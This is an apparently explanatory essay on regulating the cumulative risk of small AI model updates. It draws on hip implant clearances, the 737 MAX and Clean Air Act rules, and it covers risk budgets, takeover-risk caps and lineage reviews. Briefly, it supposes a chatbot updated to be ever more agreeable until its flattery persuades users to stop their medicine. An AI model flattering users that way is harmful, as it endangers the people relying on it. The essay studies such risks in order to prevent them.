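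Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denied that such contributions are harmless. If a victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, the report must change at some notch. Kagan argued that a torturer who doesn't know which notch that is should consider the average effect, which is a thousandth of the agony for each of a thousand victims. Together, that is as much harm as torturing one person fully. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that "pain" is a vague word, so a victim's report could change at a notch where the feeling did not get worse. She also argued that the average isn't always the right guide, because a person may have reason to think the critical notch is far away.

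Each update that helped take the chatbot from 4 to 9 injuries injures people, though nobody can identify them, so these updates are not harmless in Parfit's sense. Flattery is closer to what Parfit describes. Suppose twenty updates each make a chatbot slightly more agreeable. Users can't tell any version from the next, but the last version persuades 40 people per million to stop taking their medicine, and the original persuaded none. On Kagan's reasoning, each update should count as harming two people per million on average. On Nefsky's reasoning, a developer may have no good reason to assign that figure to its own update. A reviewer who compares the original with the last version doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because 40 people per million are harmed on either view.

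### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Regulators of other products faced this problem long before AI developers did. The FDA clears a new medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called its predicate. Once cleared, the new device can be the predicate for the next one.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced DePuy's ASR XL, an implant in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, through a chain of 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the implant without requiring a clinical trial of it. The chain led back to metal hips sold before 1976, when Congress created the clearance system. Surgeons had since abandoned those designs because too many failed. DePuy recalled its ASR implants in 2010, after surgeons had used about 93,000 of them. Roughly one patient in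 eight needed another operation within five years.

Every device in the chain could satisfy the rule, because the rule compared each device with its predicate without checking whether the predicate was safe. In 2011, a US Institute of Medicine committee pointed out that nobody had systematically assessed the devices already on sale in 1976, and recommended replacing the system. The FDA kept the system, but in 2016 it began to require full approval, with evidence of safety and effectiveness, for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. In 2023 it also published draft advice on choosing better predicates.

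The EU code of practice has a similar weakness. It exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but the reference can be an unassessed model from before July 2025. Later reference models face a stricter rule, which should prevent a chain of comparisons as long as the hip implant's, but a developer could keep comparing new models with the same old one.

### The 737 MAX

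The FAA, which regulates American aviation, first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967. Boeing applied to amend that certificate for the 737 MAX instead of seeking a new one, and the FAA approved the plane in 2017. Amending the certificate saved Boeing from repeating work on parts that had not changed, and pilots needed less retraining because the cockpit was familiar.

The FAA already had a rule against indefinite amendment. Under its changed product rule, adopted in 2000, an altered aircraft must meet current standards unless the change is not significant, the area in question is unaffected, or compliance would be impractical or of little benefit. The FAA must also judge whether a change is significant in the context of all previous relevant changes, so on paper, changes to the 737 could not be exempted just because each one was small.

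The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. MCAS repeatedly forced down the noses of two aircraft, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

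A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found in 2019 that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. It recommended that regulators evaluate every change for its effect on the whole aircraft. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to work towards this, and set a two-year deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. When the deadline came, Congress exempted the remaining MAX models in exchange for other safety improvements.

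A cumulative rule therefore does little good if the people applying it still examine the parts separately. OpenAI had the same problem on a smaller scale with its GPT-4o update, in which each change had looked beneficial in the company's tests.

### Adding up a power plant's changes

The US Clean Air Act comes closest to Feinberg's proposal. In areas with serious or severe smog, a plant must add each increase in its emissions of volatile organic compounds to its other net increases over five years. Once the sum exceeds 25 tons, the latest increase no longer counts as trivial. A plant that added 6 tons a year would pass the limit in the fifth year.

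Elsewhere the test is weaker, because a change usually needs review only if it causes a significant increase by itself, such as 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and the plant's net increase over about five years is also significant. A company could make several unrelated changes that each add 39 tons a year without triggering a review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats changes as one project if they are substantially related, which leaves companies and regulators to argue about which changes are related.

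They have also argued about the unit of measurement. Duke Energy rebuilt parts of its old coal-fired units so they could run more hours a year. The company argued that it needed no permit because the units emitted no more per hour than before. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that the EPA could count the yearly total instead of the hourly rate. The invented release A.3 raises the same issue, since a test of single conversations would miss the tenfold rise in users.

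The Act also limits the total. In most areas with clean air, the average yearly concentration of sulphur dioxide may rise by no more than 20 micrograms per cubic metre above a fixed baseline. In large national parks the limit is 2. New plants use up this allowance roughly in the order they apply, so if the first takes 18, only 2 remain for the rest. A separate national standard caps the concentration itself. Applicants calculate their effect with computer models of how pollution spreads, because measurements can't show which plant a given microgram came from. A regulator can therefore run a cap without perfect attribution, provided that the models are good and it can measure the total.

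### One series under different rules

Each of these approaches has an AI equivalent. Suppose a developer updates a model every four months, and each update raises the rate of some harm by 10%, starting from 4 cases per million users.

| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Review an update that is more than 25% worse than the previous release | No review, ever |
| Review an update that is more than 25% worse than the last fully reviewed version | The third update triggers a review, at 5.3 per million |
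| Review when the updates of the past six months add up to more than 25% | No review, because only two updates fall within any six months |
| Review the whole system every year, whatever has changed | The first review takes place after a year, at 5.3 per million |
| Release nothing that brings the rate above 6 per million | The fifth update can't go out, because it would raise the rate to 6.4 |

The length of the window matters, since a one-year window would include three updates and trigger a review. The table also assumes that the developer knows the rate before release. In practice, the developer would have to estimate it from tests, and the errors can accumulate too. If each test can detect only a rise of 15% or more, every update in the series will show "no significant difference" from the one before.

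*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests checking whether the upper end of the confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies, is below the limit. An uncertain result then calls for a larger test instead of counting as a pass. The paper also suggests treating small gains in capability as triggers for a broader or deeper search for hazards. It advises against counting every detectable gain as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason to test less carefully.

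### Fixed references and common review dates

A developer can compare each of its own updates with a fixed version, by L1 distance or by rates of harm, as long as it keeps that version running. But Ziosi and colleagues find that developers share no baseline, so one company's "small increase" can't be compared with another's.

A public body such as AISI could choose an open-weight model as the common reference. Anyone could run it, and nobody could withdraw it or quietly alter the official copy. The main objection is that every new model will eventually be far ahead of it, so it will have to be replaced. If the replacement is simply the best model on the market, the baseline will again move with the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. If each release is allowed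 to be 10% riskier than the best existing model, a yearly risk of 1% could reach 6.7% after twenty releases. One solution, drawn from the hip implant case, is to let only a fully reviewed model become the new reference.

In a periodic full review, the reviewer examines the system as people now use it, with its current tools, memory and number of users, and judges whether it is safe enough. The reviewer does not need to measure how much has changed. Such reviews would catch the effects of gradual changes from many sources, including those in the outside world.

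The strongest objection to periodic reviews is that even one every six months may be too slow when abilities grow quickly. At the rate AISI estimated in early 2026, the cybersecurity tasks that leading models can complete would become about 2.4 times as long in those six months, so periodic reviews also need a trigger that can start a review sooner.

Companies also review their models at different times, which makes the total hard to see. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal on an online forum, would put all leading developers on one schedule of training, evaluation and approval, and enforce it through market access. An authority that received every assessment in the same month could add them up. A common schedule would also reduce the pressure to skip tests in order to launch before a rival. But a developer with a safe improvement or an urgent fix might have to wait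 for the next date, so the schedule would need the same exception for safety fixes as any other review.

### What can a window add up?

A rule that sums changes over a period needs a common unit. The Clean Air Act measures emissions in tons and totals each pollutant separately, so a plant can't offset an increase in sulphur dioxide by emitting less soot. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a developer could offset weaker refusals of hacking requests with stronger refusals of self-harm requests.

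Risk managers in some fields allow such trades. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if the operator has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. This is reasonable when the same people face both risks and the harms are alike, but much less reasonable when risk falls for teenagers and rises for hospitals. Reviewers should therefore probably add up each kind of harm separately within a window for AI.

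Each developer could keep the running totals, and a regulator could combine the totals for the same harm. The sums would be rough, because effects may overlap or may multiply, as they did in the step from 6 to 9. A developer could also space out its updates to keep them in different windows, but combining the window with a fixed reference removes most of the benefit.

### Budgets for total risk

The most direct approach is to cap total risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes risk tolerance, the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI, as a budget that developers may divide among different risks. A developer might accept a higher risk of cyberattacks in exchange for better coding ability, which would leave less of its budget for other dangers.

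The developer would then turn the budget into paired thresholds. One is set on a sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking benchmark, and the other on the protection required at that score. In the framework's fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on the benchmark must have a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage below 1%. If the developer can't provide the protection, it has to pause development.

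*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that regulators should set the tolerance for risk through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. The FAA accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No AI developer had stated its tolerance in this way when the framework was published in February 2025, so each company's safeguards implied a tolerance that outsiders could not determine.

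*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that companies defined unacceptable systems by their capabilities and did not seem to use limits on risk itself. Progress since then has been slow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance. It gives partial credit for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but finds that the company did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. xAI is one exception to the usual practice. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to these documents, a later version of xAI's framework promises to judge "the overall systemic risk" as well as each risk separately.

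### One per cent a month

The most specific proposal for limiting the risk from several companies is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). As an example, it suggests requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. Existential risk here means mainly the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity or drives it to extinction.

Independent assessors would have the same access as a company's employees. They would estimate the risk for a coming period, because an assessment after the event would be useless for a disaster that can happen only once. The official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company.

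The 1% comes from an illustrative calculation. The assessors suppose that AI would take 1.5 years, at full speed, to progress from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at almost every mental task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% without the policy and around 40% with it. Spread over three companies, that comes to roughly 1% per company per month. The arithmetic is easy to check, if the risks are independent:

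total risk = 1 − 0.99^(companies × months)

With three companies, the total reaches 40% after 17 months. The formula also shows that a monthly limit doesn't cap the total. If the same three companies stayed within their limits for three years, the total would reach 66%. If six companies did so for 17 months, it would reach 64%. To hold the total at 40%, a regulator would have to lower the monthly limit whenever a company joined or the period grew longer.

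AI Futures Project calls its own threshold enormously high compared with the FAA's, but doubts that companies could easily achieve even 1% during such rapid change. It would also adjust the target to what other countries do, relaxing it if China accelerated. That may be realistic, but it has the same problem as the clauses about competitors, because a budget that grows when a rival takes more risk no longer limits the total risk.

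Probabilities are awkward to budget because they don't add up. Economists often add up hazards instead, where the hazard is the rate at which a disaster threatens to happen at each moment:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that tries to minimise the total hazard over the whole period, subject to limits on lost customer services and on delays. In the model, moving computing power from customers to early safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with. By the formula, each cut removes about half of the total hazard, even though the probability falls by 24 percentage points in the first case and 11 in the second. These results depend on the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real systems, but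 they show why a regulator might prefer to budget hazard, which it can add across months and companies.

### Can anyone measure the total?

The strongest objection to a cap is that nobody can measure the absolute risk it limits, which Williams and colleagues consider harder to quantify than marginal risk. No instrument can measure a 1% chance of human disempowerment the way a utility can measure sulphur dioxide in the air. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and the average of their estimates would still look precise.

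The difficulty remains even with more mathematics. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a formal budget for a single deployed system that limits the risk from each of its data, hardware and models. The monitoring system continuously estimates these risks from the AI's behavior and can restrict a component that seems to be using too much of its budget. But Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the component risks generally can't be observed directly, and they do not claim that the split between components identifies causes. Their guarantees hold only if the estimates are well calibrated and the available interventions can reduce the risk.

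There is also no agreed way to combine different harms. Ziosi and colleagues point out that economic damage, deaths, manipulation and rights violations may have no common scale, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

Some of this supports designing the limit differently. British nuclear regulators use two limits. They call a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between such limits, the usual principle is that operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI regulator could set two limits with a wider gap between them and focus on the cases in the middle. It would then not need to distinguish 0.9% from 1.1%.

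A regulator could also set limits on things it can measure directly. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to devote, for example, 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. Another of its options would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Auditors could check compliance with either limit more easily than they could check an estimate of existential risk. But such limits slow safe work as well as dangerous work. According to AI Futures Project, fixed shares of computing power would also cause most of their delay while AI was still relatively weak, when delay is least useful.

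### Who gets the budget?

A cap shared by several developers also needs a rule for dividing it. If the allowance goes to whoever applies first, as it does for sulphur dioxide, companies have a reason to hurry, which a safety rule should discourage. Equal shares would give a company with 500 million users the same allowance as one with 5,000.

Trading is a third possibility. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computation used to serve AI models, to make the industry more efficient. It compares these with credit schemes, which reward each company for doing better than its baseline. Credit schemes don't cap total emissions, so emissions can still rise as the economy grows. Limits on marginal risk have the same gap, because every release can comply while the total risk increases.

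Trading allowances works better for computation than for risk. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it doesn't matter which company holds the allowance. But sellers of risk allowances would profit from exaggerating how safe their systems are, and a chance of catastrophe estimated at 1% could then be much higher. A regulator would have to approve each risk estimate before a trade, which would remove much of the market's advantage.

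### Reviewing a whole lineage

A lineage review examines the full series of versions behind a model to check whether the evidence for each release is still valid, which even a good cap does not establish. For each claim in the safety assessment, the reviewer finds out which version produced the evidence, what has changed since, and whether the original assumptions still hold. If the assessment of A.3 cites a study of biological risk that used Model A, the reviewer has to ask whether the extra training, the browser or the larger number of users could have changed the result.

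This approach would probably have helped with both the hip implant and the 737 MAX, because in each case the problem was in something that reviewers had carried forward. It needs good records more than new measurements. For each version, the developer would have to record the parent version, the changes, and which tests it repeated and which it didn't. A full lineage review before every minor release would take too long, but a developer could do one after a set number of updates, or whenever the current version differed greatly from the last fully reviewed one.

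Reviewing small gains together is harder when a model's lineage crosses company boundaries. A fine-tuned model may descend from several open models or from the outputs of a rival's closed model, and its developer may not want to admit using a rival's outputs. A registry could require each publisher to name the models it built on. A regulator could also receive commercially sensitive details in confidence and check whether several products inherited the same untested assumption. The objection is that companies would have to hand over the history of their most valuable products, and that the smallest company in a lineage would often have the least reliable records.

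A proposal published by Lawfare, a website on law and security, would make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay. This could give each company a financial reason to monitor its rivals for carelessness. The scheme is modeled on American associations through which insurers cover the obligations of an insolvent member. It is less useful for the chatbot that went from 4 to 9 injuries per million, because a large developer could afford to pay those claims. And if the harm built up through updates by several companies, a court would still have to hold one of them liable before the others had any excess to share.
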